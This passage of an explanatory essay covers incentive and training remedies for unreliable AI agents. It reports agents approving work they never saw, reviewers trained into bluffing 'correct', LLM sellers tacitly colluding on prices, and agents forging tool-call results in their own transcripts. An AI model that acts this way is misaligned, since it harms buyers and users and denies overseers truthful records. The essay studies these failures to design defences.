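Without the log, rejecting is always better by one point, even if the partner is right 99.9 per cent of the time. When the log is available, a correct verdict earns more than a rejection without evidence, so an agent cannot do best by rejecting everything. A simple program determines whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and checking that at least 99 per cent of them appear in the partner's messages.

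During training, the agents still see the old points and feedback, and only the score used to adjust the model is new. PROVE also scores the other steps that lead to a verdict. A private note gets the score of the agent's next verdict, which discourages notes that lead an agent to abandon the rule. Steps in the agent's own task are scored by whether its answer was correct. When Luo and colleagues left out this last score, the model solved 80.8 per cent of tasks after four rounds of training, compared with 86.7 per cent when they included it.

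Qwen3.6-27B was trained on 192 games of six episodes and tested on ten new sequences of ten episodes each. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent, a single episode out of 100. The model solved 86.5 per cent of its own tasks, down from 87.0 per cent. It had not simply learned to reject, because it accepted about as often as before when the log could be sent and did arrive. Across both settings, it rejected 70.4 per cent of faulty work, up from 25.0 per cent.

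The trained agents rejected more, so they were still told more than three times as often as the untrained ones that their verdict was wrong. But they wrote notes that loosened the rule less than half as often, and they acted on such notes in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the untrained agents. The effect persisted when the wording of the rule and the length of the messages changed. When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, it accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69 per cent.

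All these tests used one game and one kind of rule. Luo and colleagues do not know how far the training carries over to other rules, and the method needs a rule whose evidence a program can recognise. A program that can tell whether the log arrived can also block any approval without one, even if the agents are untrained. The training is more useful if agents also follow the rule where no such program is installed, but this remains untested. A work log can also be false. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents forged tool calls in their own transcripts, so Luo and colleagues recommend logs that the agents cannot alter.

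### Training a reviewer to keep looking

PROVE teaches an agent to wait for evidence, but a code reviewer has to produce evidence itself. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when training makes a reviewer give up looking for it. Their models read a program and answer either "correct", which no test can fully confirm, or "buggy" with an example input on which the program fails. The training reward is *b* for every "correct" and *r* for every example that does make the program fail. If the program has a bug, a model that bluffs with "correct" always gets *b*, while a model that searches for the bug gets *r* only if it finds a failing input.

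If *s* is the model's success rate at finding working examples, it should keep looking when

*s* × *r* > *b*

This condition is the same as the one for checking, except that the safe payment *b* replaces the cost of a check. One of their models succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time before this training, so the payment for a working example had to be at least 1.36 times the payment for an unchecked "correct". In seven settings with small models, which also included logic problems and school mathematics, the model ended up bluffing nearly every time in most runs well below the threshold, but in no run above it.

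A bigger prize helps only up to a point. When the expected prize was three times the safe payment, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. Truebit limits false alarms by taking the whole deposit of a challenger who is wrong, whereas a model that wrongly reported a bug in this experiment lost only the safe payment.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large prize and reducing it once the model improves at the task. On one set of logic problems, models trained this way gave the honest answer in at least 67 per cent of cases at the reduced prize. Models trained at that prize from the start fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and recovered to 47 per cent at most.

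Developers have also planted errors during training. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that a model had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They had to confirm that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then used this material to train better critics by showing them what to look for. Truebit's planted errors serve a different purpose, which is to give verifiers a reason to check.

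### Who can use which remedy

Unlike the cryptocurrency remedies, which change only what an agent earns, the training remedies change the agent itself, so they require access to the model's weights or a developer willing to retrain it.

| Remedy | What the designer must control | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors with a jackpot (Truebit) | Tasks, deposits and prizes | Verifiers want the prize, and others can reproduce the work exactly |
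| Fines and trap blocks (Reynouard and colleagues) | Proposals and deposits | Members fear the fine and decide separately, and a program can prove that a block is invalid |
| Random audits (Lin and Zhang) | Payments and the choice of jobs to audit | Auditors are reliable and seldom flag honest work |
| Rewarding evidence (PROVE) | Training | A program can tell whether the evidence arrived |
| Paying enough for bugs found (Bottman and Oblomkov) | Training | A program can confirm that a reported bug is real |

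The operator of a pipeline can use all of these methods if it runs models with public weights, and all but the training if it rents a model it cannot retrain. It also needs fines less, because it can plant faults to find out which agents still check the work and replace those that don't. Agents that run on the same model are likely to miss the same faults, so if several reviewers all pass a planted bug, the cause may be a weakness in the model rather than a lack of effort.

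When the agents belong to different users, no one can retrain them all, but the operator of the shared service can refuse approvals that arrive without evidence. The operator should do this from the start, because changing the payments later may not stop agents from approving unseen work. In Cahyono's experiments, many agents continued to do so after the reward for it had ended.

An open market has to rely on payments and planted faults, and on agents that respond to them. If one job in 100 contains a planted fault, a reviewer that approves everything will on average get through 99 jobs before it reaches one, and its operator can then bring it back under a new name. Lin and Zhang address this problem in their own market by always auditing a newcomer's first job and auditing later ones less often as the pay it is owed builds up. A market for reviewers could plant its faults on the same schedule.

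## What stops agents from colluding?

Fines and planted faults give a reviewer a reason to check, as long as each reviewer decides separately. Many incentive results depend on this condition. Reynouard and colleagues assume it, while Aiyer and colleagues count anyone who colludes as Byzantine. The assumption keeps the proofs manageable. With ten participants, a designer who worries only about lone rule-breakers has ten cases to consider, while one who worries about collusion must also consider 1,013 possible groups of two or more. The assumption also seems reasonable among strangers, who cannot enforce a contract to break the rules and would each be tempted to betray the others.

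Agents that interact repeatedly can reward and punish one another through their ordinary actions, so they can get the same result as a cartel without a contract or even a message. Economists call this tacit collusion and have studied it mainly in markets, where it keeps prices high.

### How patience keeps prices high

Suppose Ana and Ben both sell lamps, which cost them $10 each. In a week, each sells 40 lamps, minus two for every dollar of their own price, plus one for every dollar of the other's price. To keep things simple, they can charge either $20 or $25. Each seller's weekly profit is then:

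| Own price | Other charges $20 | Other charges $25 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $200 | $250 |
| $25 | $150 | $225 |

If the two shops compete for only one week, $20 is the better choice for each, whatever the other does. It would also be the Nash equilibrium if they could choose any price, while a monopolist who owned both shops would charge $25.

Now suppose they compete every week, with no known last week. Each charges $25 until someone charges less, and $20 every week after that. If Ana undercuts Ben, she gains $25 this week but loses $25 in every later week. Let δ be her patience, which is what a dollar next week is worth to her today. Her later losses are then worth 25 × δ/(1 − δ) dollars today. If δ is 0.9, that is $225, so she keeps her price up. If δ is 0.3, it is about $11, so she undercuts. She breaks even when δ is 0.5.

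Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition. Let *H* be a seller's profit when both charge the high price, *U* the profit from undercutting alone, and *N* the profit when both charge the competitive price. The high price can last if, for both sellers,

δ ≥ (*U* − *H*)/(*U* − *N*)

The sellers can collude without either one proposing it. Ana can raise her price one week and see whether Ben follows. If both are patient enough, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, so the usual test of whether rules are safe cannot rule out this kind of collusion. Charging $20 every week is also an equilibrium, so the theory shows only that tacit collusion is possible. If both knew which week was the last, the high price would unravel backwards from that week, as cooperation did in Halpern and Teague's secret sharing.

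The punishment also requires Ben to notice that Ana has undercut him. If he notices with probability ρ, Ana keeps her price up only if

δ ≥ (*U* − *H*)/(*U* − *H* + ρ(*H* − *N*))

In the lamp example, the patience Ana needs is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the chance that Ben notices her cheating. It rises from 0.5 if he always notices to 0.67 if he notices half the time, and to 0.91 if he notices one time in ten. Because Ana's temptation to cheat depends on what Ben can see, one badly informed seller can be enough to end the collusion.

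### What AI agents do when they set prices

Early evidence comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each product cost $1 to supply. The competitive price (the Nash price for a single round) was $1.47, and the monopoly price was $1.92. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and could see the prices of the last 100 rounds. They could not communicate, and their instructions did not suggest colluding.

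Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions of the agents' instructions. One version reminded agents that a lower price usually sells more, but the average price was still $1.69, or 15 per cent above the competitive price. The other stressed that profit mattered most and led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues retested the second version with GPT-5.2 in 2026, the average was $1.79, or 22 per cent above the competitive price.

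To find out why, they restarted the GPT-4 runs at many points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so worry about retaliation helps keep prices up. Telling agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit made almost no difference. This is consistent with the theory, because an agent can prefer earlier profit and still be patient enough to collude. By the condition above, the monopoly price can last in this market if δ is at least about 0.39.

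Anthropic put between three and eight profit-maximising agents in a pricing game where each paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matching is weaker evidence, because competition can also lead identical sellers to charge the same price, and Anthropic doesn't report how far prices stood above the competitive level.

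Sellers in a real market may use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested such a market with four sellers and a cheap model from each of four families: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. The setup was the same as in Fish and colleagues' experiment except for the number of sellers, which changes the competitive price to $1.33 and the monopoly price to $2.05. Lee tested eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each and no communication between sellers.

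The table covers the last 50 rounds. The profit column shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured, so a negative figure means they earned less than they would have by competing. Lee counts a run as settled if at most five of those rounds had a price change.

| Four sellers | Price above competitive level | Share of extra monopoly profit | Settled runs out of 20 |
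|---|---|---|---|
| All Gemini | 72% | 72% | 19 |
| All Claude | 44% | 79% | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 13% | 24% | 14 |
| All GPT | 97% | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 56% | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 37% | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 17% | 33% | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 55% | 35% | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 16% | −4% | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 16% | −11% | 2 |
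| One of each | 6% | 2% | 5 |

A monopolist would charge 54 per cent above the competitive price. Prices in the all-GPT markets rose far higher than that, but the sellers mostly drifted upwards until too many buyers left. Buyers suffered more than they would under a cartel, and the sellers gained nothing. Similarly, in four of the all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at its opening price of $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

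Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Overall, the mixed markets captured 31 per cent of the extra profit and the uniform ones 40 per cent, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers colluded more successfully than four of either. Only the market with one seller from each family was clearly more competitive than the average uniform market, and that result was significant on only one of Lee's two tests after correction for the number of comparisons.

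Lee traces the differences to each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. Gemini agents always opened at $3.00 and Claude agents at $2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped reacting, so the market stayed at the price level it had reached. Gemini's high opening price pulled the final price up, but its partners benefited more than it did. In the markets Gemini and DeepSeek shared, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79, a six-cent difference that gave DeepSeek a much larger profit.

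Ana and Ben's high prices seem to depend more on the agents' inertia than on a credible threat. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini agents lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents only 18 per cent. A seller also gains by undercutting, since dropping to $1.50 while three others hold the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. A more calculating seller could have broken up such a cartel for its own benefit, so in this case a rational agent might be better for buyers than a passive one.

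### When differences between sellers matter

Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion among agents is fragile. They used the same kind of market with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, and ran each arrangement ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds in a row.

Each experiment changed one thing at a time. In some runs, one seller cared only about the current round, had no access to its rival's past prices, or used a smaller model. In others, one seller was a Q-learning program, an older type of software that learns by trial and error which price pays best in each situation.

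| Sellers | Price | Above competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one that cares only about the current round | $1.62 | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| One agent, one Q-learning program that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| One large model, one small | $1.78 | 21% |
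| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 15% |

The last three margins differ from the 36, 11 and 3 per cent that Keppo and colleagues report, because they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In this market, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Three agents charged the full monopoly price for a market of three. Five agents never kept their prices close together long enough to count as colluding, but buyers still paid clearly more than the competitive price.

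More sellers make collusion harder. Two agents took 195 rounds on average to settle, three took 208 and four took 542. This agrees with the theory. A seller who undercuts can take customers from several rivals at once, so the patience needed to hold the monopoly price in this market rises from about 0.39 with two sellers to 0.56 with four.

The Q-learning program disrupted collusion for a different reason. The language-model agent held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program kept jumping between prices and never responded. A difference in model size did not disrupt collusion. The larger model set the price level and the smaller one followed, much as Lee's sellers followed Gemini.

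Collusion is also more fragile with some models than with others. Keppo and colleagues repeated some tests with GPT-5-mini, five times each. Two patient agents charged $2.31. The price fell to $2.00 when one agent was impatient and to $2.09 when the agents had unequal data, both still above the monopoly price of $1.92. Differences between the agents lowered the price, as the theory predicts, but it stayed far above the competitive level.

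A marketplace has little control over how patient its sellers are, since their operators choose how patient to make them and profit from high prices. It can hide each seller's past prices from the others, which makes undercutting harder to detect. But buyers need to see current prices, and a seller in an open market can pose as a buyer to collect them.

### Collusion inside a team

An observer can look for collusion in a market by comparing prices with what competition would produce, but cooperation in a team is not suspicious by itself because the agents are supposed to cooperate. *Colosseum* (2026) deals with teams that coordinate through message boards, where some members may work together towards a goal other than the team's. A simple example is two coding agents that approve each other's work without looking at it.

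The method measures regret, the gap between the team's result and the best possible result for its official objective. *Colosseum* makes this measurable by using distributed constraint optimisation problems, in which each agent controls some of the decisions and a fixed formula scores every combination. For example, four agents might schedule computing jobs where the best schedule scores 100. If two of them privately agree to put each other's jobs first and the schedule scores 80, the regret is 20. The tasks avoid long chains of decisions, so an auditor does not have to work out whether the coalition or the delayed effect of an earlier choice caused a loss.

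Regret alone does not prove collusion, because incompetent agents cause it too. The agent teams that Paliskara and colleagues studied lost a lot of value because agents did not act or missed messages. Messages alone do not prove collusion either, since agents may discuss a plan and not carry it out. *Colosseum* therefore examines messages and actions together. An auditor needs access to both, and a score for the best possible result. A company may have such a score for a scheduling problem but seldom has one for a piece of writing or software.

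### A rule in the prompt and a rule with fines

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this instruction with a rule backed by penalties. The comparison used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each made two products, one of which each could make more cheaply. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other.

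Some specialisation is normal when costs differ, so the researchers measured how far the firms' specialisation, and each product's dependence on a single firm, exceeded the levels in the Nash equilibrium. They converted the results into a score from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). They ran 90 markets under each set of rules, using three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

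| Outcome | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% of runs | 5.6% of runs |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prompt rule hardly helped, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Under the penalty system, a program checked the firms' published output for four signs of collusion: parallel changes in output, unusually similar quantities, one firm dominating a product, and one firm concentrating on a single product. The first violation brought a warning. Further violations brought fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension of about five rounds. Firms that returned to normal competition for two rounds could earn credits towards lower fines.

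Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculate that a fine deters collusion if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least the extra profit from colluding. The same condition applies to a deposit when a cheat keeps the gain. In the lamp market, collusion earns each seller an extra $25 a week. A fine of 35 per cent on Ana's $225 is about $79, which is enough to deter her if the program catches at least 32 per cent of collusive weeks.

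The threat of fines alone was not enough to deter agents. The system issued 427 fines and sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, so agents typically broke the rule first and changed their behaviour after being fined. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the score uses two of the measures that trigger penalties. A firm that learned to stay just below the limits would look less collusive whether or not buyers were better off. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might exploit fixed limits in this way. The lower profits suggest a real change, but the fines may account for part of the drop.

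Keppo and colleagues found, by contrast, that an instruction to avoid collusion worked very well on GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents lowered their price from $2.31 to $1.04, which was close to cost and well below the competitive price. The results may differ because the markets did. Cutting its price is an obvious way for a seller to comply, while a firm that concentrates on its cheaper product may not recognise this as collusion. The instructions were also worded differently. However, the operator writes the prompt, and Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to include such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to check whether they did.

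### Paying members to inform

A designer can also look for evidence of collusion inside the group. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots and other machines that AI agents control. It argues that collusion in the physical world is hard to spot from outside, because a robot that deliberately drops an object looks much like one whose grip slipped.

Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports collusion gets a reward from the deposits of the agents it exposes. It must also put down a smaller deposit with the report, which it loses if the report is false. Encryption hides the informer's identity, and a smart contract pays the reward so that not even the system's manager learns who received it. Running the contract costs about $0.30.

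Suppose three robots have each deposited $100 and would each earn $30 by colluding. If an informer receives the other two deposits, a robot earns $200 by reporting the collusion, compared with $30 for staying silent. An informer must also put down a separate deposit with the report, which discourages false accusations. If the manager wrongly believes one false report in ten, a liar gains $200 a tenth of the time and loses this second deposit the rest of the time, so it must be at least about $22 to make lying unprofitable.

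In simulations and tests with real machines, the method brought performance close to that of a group without collusion. But Liu and colleagues recognise that the colluders can respond with deposits of their own. If each robot must put up $170 and loses it by informing, reporting is worth only $30, the same as silence. Hiding the informer's name helps if the group has to know whom to punish. Chung and Liu-Zhang's coalition of validators doesn't need to know, because every conspirator loses its extra deposit as soon as the protocol punishes any of them. If the robots copied this rule, an informer would lose its $170 even if nobody found out who it was. The designer would have to raise the reward, and the colluders could raise their deposits to match as long as they could afford to lock up the money.

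Some agents may tell the truth without being rewarded for it. Cahyono's colluding GPT-6-Luna agents did, but only when an auditor questioned them. In a real evaluation, agents that should have been working in isolation coordinated, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others.

Liu and colleagues assume that the manager is honest and can tell a true report from a false one. That is plausible if the informer can hand over the messages in which the robots made their plan. Tacit collusion leaves no such messages, so an informer among Lee's sellers could only hand over prices that everyone had already seen. The GPT sellers drifted above the monopoly price and earned less than they would have by competing, while the Claude sellers captured most of a monopolist's extra profit. A judge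 who went by prices alone would punish the GPT sellers more severely.

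## Can an AI agent be made to pay for misbehaving?

Penalizing an agent takes more than picking out the right seller. The offender must have something to lose and an identity that it cannot simply discard. Someone must prove the fault, and the offender must not control whoever imposes the penalty. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks usually meets all of these conditions, because it has a deposit, its signing key identifies which deposit to take, the two signatures prove the offence, and the other validators can record the penalty. An AI agent that gives bad advice may not meet any of these conditions.

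### Something to lose

An agent's deposit normally belongs to its operator, so the operator loses the money if a market takes it. The fine can change the agent's conduct if the operator responds by supervising the agent better, changing it or replacing it, or if the agent reads about the fine and takes it into account. The agent's own response is unreliable, because some models kept misbehaving after reading about a penalty in tests by Zaman and colleagues and by Cahyono.

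Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, aim their penalties at the operator. They describe an economy in which agents with different owners vote on rules, bid for tasks and do the work under smart contracts. A registrar links every agent to a human owner, and any tool or further agent that it creates has the same owner. If an agent breaks the rules, its owner can lose money. To deter a lone cheat, the stake *s* must satisfy

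*P* × *r* × *s* > *δ* × *V*

where *P* is the chance of detection, *r* is the share of the stake that the offender then loses, *V* is the value of the whole mission and *δ* is the share of that value a cheat could extract. This is the usual deterrence condition for a cheat who keeps the gain, except that the market may take only part of the deposit.

For a high-risk task, Ruan and Zhang arrive at a stake of about 3.76 times *V*, so the operator of a $100,000 mission has to lock up about $376,000. That deposit would be just enough to deter cheating if a cheat could take the full $100,000 and had a 27 per cent chance of losing the whole deposit.

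The operator gets the money back if all goes well, so a rich operator gives up only the interest, which on $376,000 at 5 per cent a year is about $1,570 a month. But a small operator may not have $376,000, however reliable its agent is, and an operator with ten such tasks in progress needs $3.76 million. Ruan and Zhang recognise that small operators can't afford such stakes and suggest that they pool their money.

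Pooling restores some of the incentive to steal. If ten operators contribute $37,600 each, one that steals $100,000 loses only its own share, and the other nine lose the rest. The pool deters fraud only if its members vet and watch one another, or can recover their losses from the offender.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compensate users from a deposit. The company that provides an agent locks up the deposit and makes specific promises, for example that its email assistant will write only to people on an approved list. A user who proves that the agent broke a promise gets a fixed payout, but this deters the provider only if the payouts would cost more than making the agent more careful.

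The reserve can also run out. In the paper's example, a provider sets aside 1 ETH and promises 0.1 ETH per violation, so the reserve covers ten claims. But its users all have copies of the same agent, so one misleading email sent to all of them could lead to a hundred valid claims at once. Ninety users would then have to wait until the provider added more money.

A penalty can also reduce an agent's influence directly. *BE-CTDE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robots and similar machines that learn a shared strategy together. A program compares each machine's movements with the strategy's recommendations, and machines that deviate too far lose tokens. The more tokens a machine has, the more its experience counts in the next update of the strategy. If its balance falls too low, it no longer contributes. In simulations with attackers, machines had up to 43 per cent fewer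 collisions under this system than under ordinary slashing.

The attackers in these simulations wanted to cause disruption and did not care about tokens, so losing them was no deterrent. The system worked by excluding the attackers from the training. Exclusion therefore helps against Byzantine agents too, whereas a fine works only on agents that mind paying it. But the system depends on a trusted coordinator, and an excluded robot can still obstruct other robots.

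### An identity that lasts

Exclusion works only if the offender stays out. Open markets have always had trouble with people who return under new names, and the problem is worse with AI because copying an agent costs almost nothing. A dishonest builder who changes his name can still work on only a few houses at a time, whereas an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent, let each build up its own record, and then cheat with them one by one, abandoning each after it is caught. The copies can also buy from and praise one another, so their records may be false from the start.

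*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that, in each period, can either work honestly for a fee or steal part of the money it is handling and start again with hardly any reputation. The agent's reputation consists of its average rating and the amount of evidence behind that rating. Together they determine how much business customers entrust to it.

Suppose an agent earns a fee of 6 per cent on the money it handles and could steal 70 per cent. Starting again costs $500, and the new identity earns so little that its income hardly matters. A dollar next week is worth 90 cents to the agent today, so an income of $1 every week is worth $10. If its reputation barely changes from week to week, its two choices are worth:

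| Weekly business | Staying honest | Cheating once and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $200 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,500 |

In this example, the agent is honest until it handles more than $5,000 a week, and then it cheats. A better reputation gives it more future income to lose but also more money to steal, and the second effect is larger, so a customer who chooses the agent with the best record gets the one with the strongest reason to cheat.

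A more patient agent behaves differently. If next week's dollar is worth 95 cents today, honesty at $10,000 a week is worth $12,000, and each improvement in reputation makes cheating less attractive. Let *θ* be the share that the agent can steal, *f* its fee and *β* the value today of a dollar next period. Without a stake, a better reputation raises the temptation to cheat if

*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*)

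One theft therefore brings in more per dollar of business than all future fees. The right-hand side is 0.6 for the impatient agent and 1.2 for the patient one. Gatta and colleagues add that *β* is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so steady work also encourages honesty.

A stake reduces what an agent gains by cheating, but it also costs honest agents the other uses of that money. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 per period, earns a 10 per cent fee, could steal 99 per cent and has a *β* of 0.95. Leaving aside what happens after a restart, honesty is worth $2,000 and cheating $990, a difference of $1,010. Suppose the agent must then post a stake of $100, and locking up a dollar costs 7.5 cents per period. Over time this costs the honest agent $150, while a cheat loses only the $100. Honesty is now worth $1,850 and cheating $890, so the difference has fallen to $960. Stakes can weaken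 the incentive to be honest in this way for agents with a lot of business when locking up a dollar costs more than 1 − *β* per period.

Honesty is still far more profitable in this example. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never makes an honest agent cheat if reputation changes very slowly and locking up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business. They leave open whether it could when the stake costs more to maintain than the agent earns in fees. They also find that honest agents work less hard when stakes are larger, because each extra customer is worth less to them. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying agents a return on it.

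In the simulations, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the offender had to start again from almost nothing than when it kept its old name with a damaged rating. Offenders' ability to take new names is therefore less of a threat if customers give strangers very little business. But this also keeps honest newcomers small, and it does not stop an operator that has several well-rated identities in reserve. The model leaves out such operators because each agent has only one identity at a time.

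ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, is a prominent attempt to give agents lasting identities. It has three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token that records its services and the address that controls it. Customers leave ratings in the reputation registry, and each marketplace decides how to combine them. The validation registry is for stronger evidence, such as a proof that an agent ran a particular program. The standard does not require anyone to reveal who is behind an agent, and one person can register many agents.

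*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined how people had used the standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that show coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once the suspect reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

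After this correction, most rated agents on Ethereum still had some valid feedback, but most on the other two chains had none. The validation registry could have made up for unreliable ratings, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) found hardly any entries in it.

ASPERN's live dashboard, *Where anyone was rated*, supports the same conclusion, though it is a rougher source and its counts have changed sharply since October. In early December 2026 it showed about 913,000 ratings, 34 per cent of them written by ten addresses. Of the 237,000 agents with any rating, 92 per cent had only one rater. A bad review does little to punish an agent if its operator can write many good ones for it.

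### Proof of the fault

Even a permanent identity is of little use if nobody can establish what the agent did wrong. Most of what AI agents get wrong leaves no proof as clear as an equivocating validator's two signatures. Suppose an agent advises a company to buy from a supplier that goes bankrupt a month later. The agent may have ignored obvious warnings or given sensible advice and been unlucky, and its signed message would be the same either way.

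A good result does not prove careful work either. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that calculate a heart patient's risk score. Both arrive at the correct score of 2, but only one checks every rule against the patient's notes. The other skips a rule and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test, although the notes mention it directly. It was right about this patient by luck and could be wrong about the next.

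Hua and colleagues avoid such cases by covering only violations that a program can detect. These include breaches of "never send money to account 183509" but not of "never send money to people I don't like".

The software records every action that an agent takes through a tool, such as sending an email, along with any permission the user gave. After each action, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far, and it regularly stores fingerprints on a blockchain. A user who suspects a violation puts down a bond and files a claim. The provider has three days to hand over the record to an independent verifier, who checks that it matches the fingerprints and whether the recorded actions broke the rule. If the provider has lost or altered the record, the user wins.

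This last provision matters because the provider holds the evidence and agents sometimes tamper with it. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a breach of the Hugging Face platform by OpenAI agents. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered the results of their tool calls.

On three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. It missed many of the others because the necessary information, such as the user's permission, appeared only in ordinary conversation. When the researchers changed the software to record such information separately, the detection rate rose to 79.8 per cent.

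The false-positive rate was then 7.4 per cent, which is a problem if violations are rare. If one run in 100 contains a violation, 1,000 runs would produce about 8 correct findings and 73 false ones, and the provider might have to pay for all of them. Users can also trick an agent into breaking a promise and then claim the money. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should follow its rules even when a user tries to mislead it.

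Verified computation gives stronger evidence about what an agent did. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular program produced a particular output from a given input. A secure chip can certify the same thing, if people trust its manufacturer. Both methods would expose an operator that charges for a large model and runs a small one, but they wouldn't show that the model was good enough for the task or that its input was true. If hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into paying a fraudster, the proof will confirm only that the agent ran correctly on that page.

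Simpler records prove even less. The fingerprint of the shared strategy in *BE-CTDE* identifies which version the machines were supposed to use, but does not prove that they ran it correctly. A signed report can still contain a false sensor reading, because the signature only proves which machine sent it.

### Paying people to agree

When a program cannot determine whether work was bad, a market can have several people or agents vote on it. The right answer is unknown, so the market cannot easily pay voters for being right. Many schemes instead pay those who vote with the majority, on the theory that everyone will tell the truth because they expect the others to. But as with the seven agents that checked software updates, voters earn just as much if they all agree on something false.

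In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described how a briber can exploit this at no cost. Suppose seven voters judge whether a product is safe, and each earns $10 for voting with the majority. The product is unsafe. The briber sets up a smart contract that pays $11 to anyone who votes "safe" and ends up in the minority. Each voter now faces these payoffs:

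| Own vote | Most others vote "unsafe" | Most others vote "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | $10 | $0 |
| "Safe" | $11 from the briber | $10 |

Voting "safe" pays more in both columns, so all seven rational voters do it. Nobody is then in the minority, so the briber pays nothing. The briber only has to lock up $33 during the vote, because at most three of seven voters can be in the minority. The attack is named after the promised sum, the normal reward *P* plus a small extra amount, epsilon.

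The attack fails if four of the seven voters are honest and vote "unsafe" regardless of the money. The verdict is then correct, and the briber owes the other three voters $11 each. So the scheme needs an honest majority, even though it was supposed to work with rational voters.

A dispute in March 2025 exposed a more direct weakness. Users of Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Holders of a digital token called UMA settle Polymarket's disputed results. Each token carries one vote, and voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake to the majority. The holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed, although the two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April. Critics accused one large holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket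 acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations but refused to give refunds.

Someone who holds both tokens and a bet can profit from a wrong verdict, and smaller voters who expect a large holder to win risk a penalty if they vote for what they believe. The dispute does not show that anyone used Buterin's bribe.

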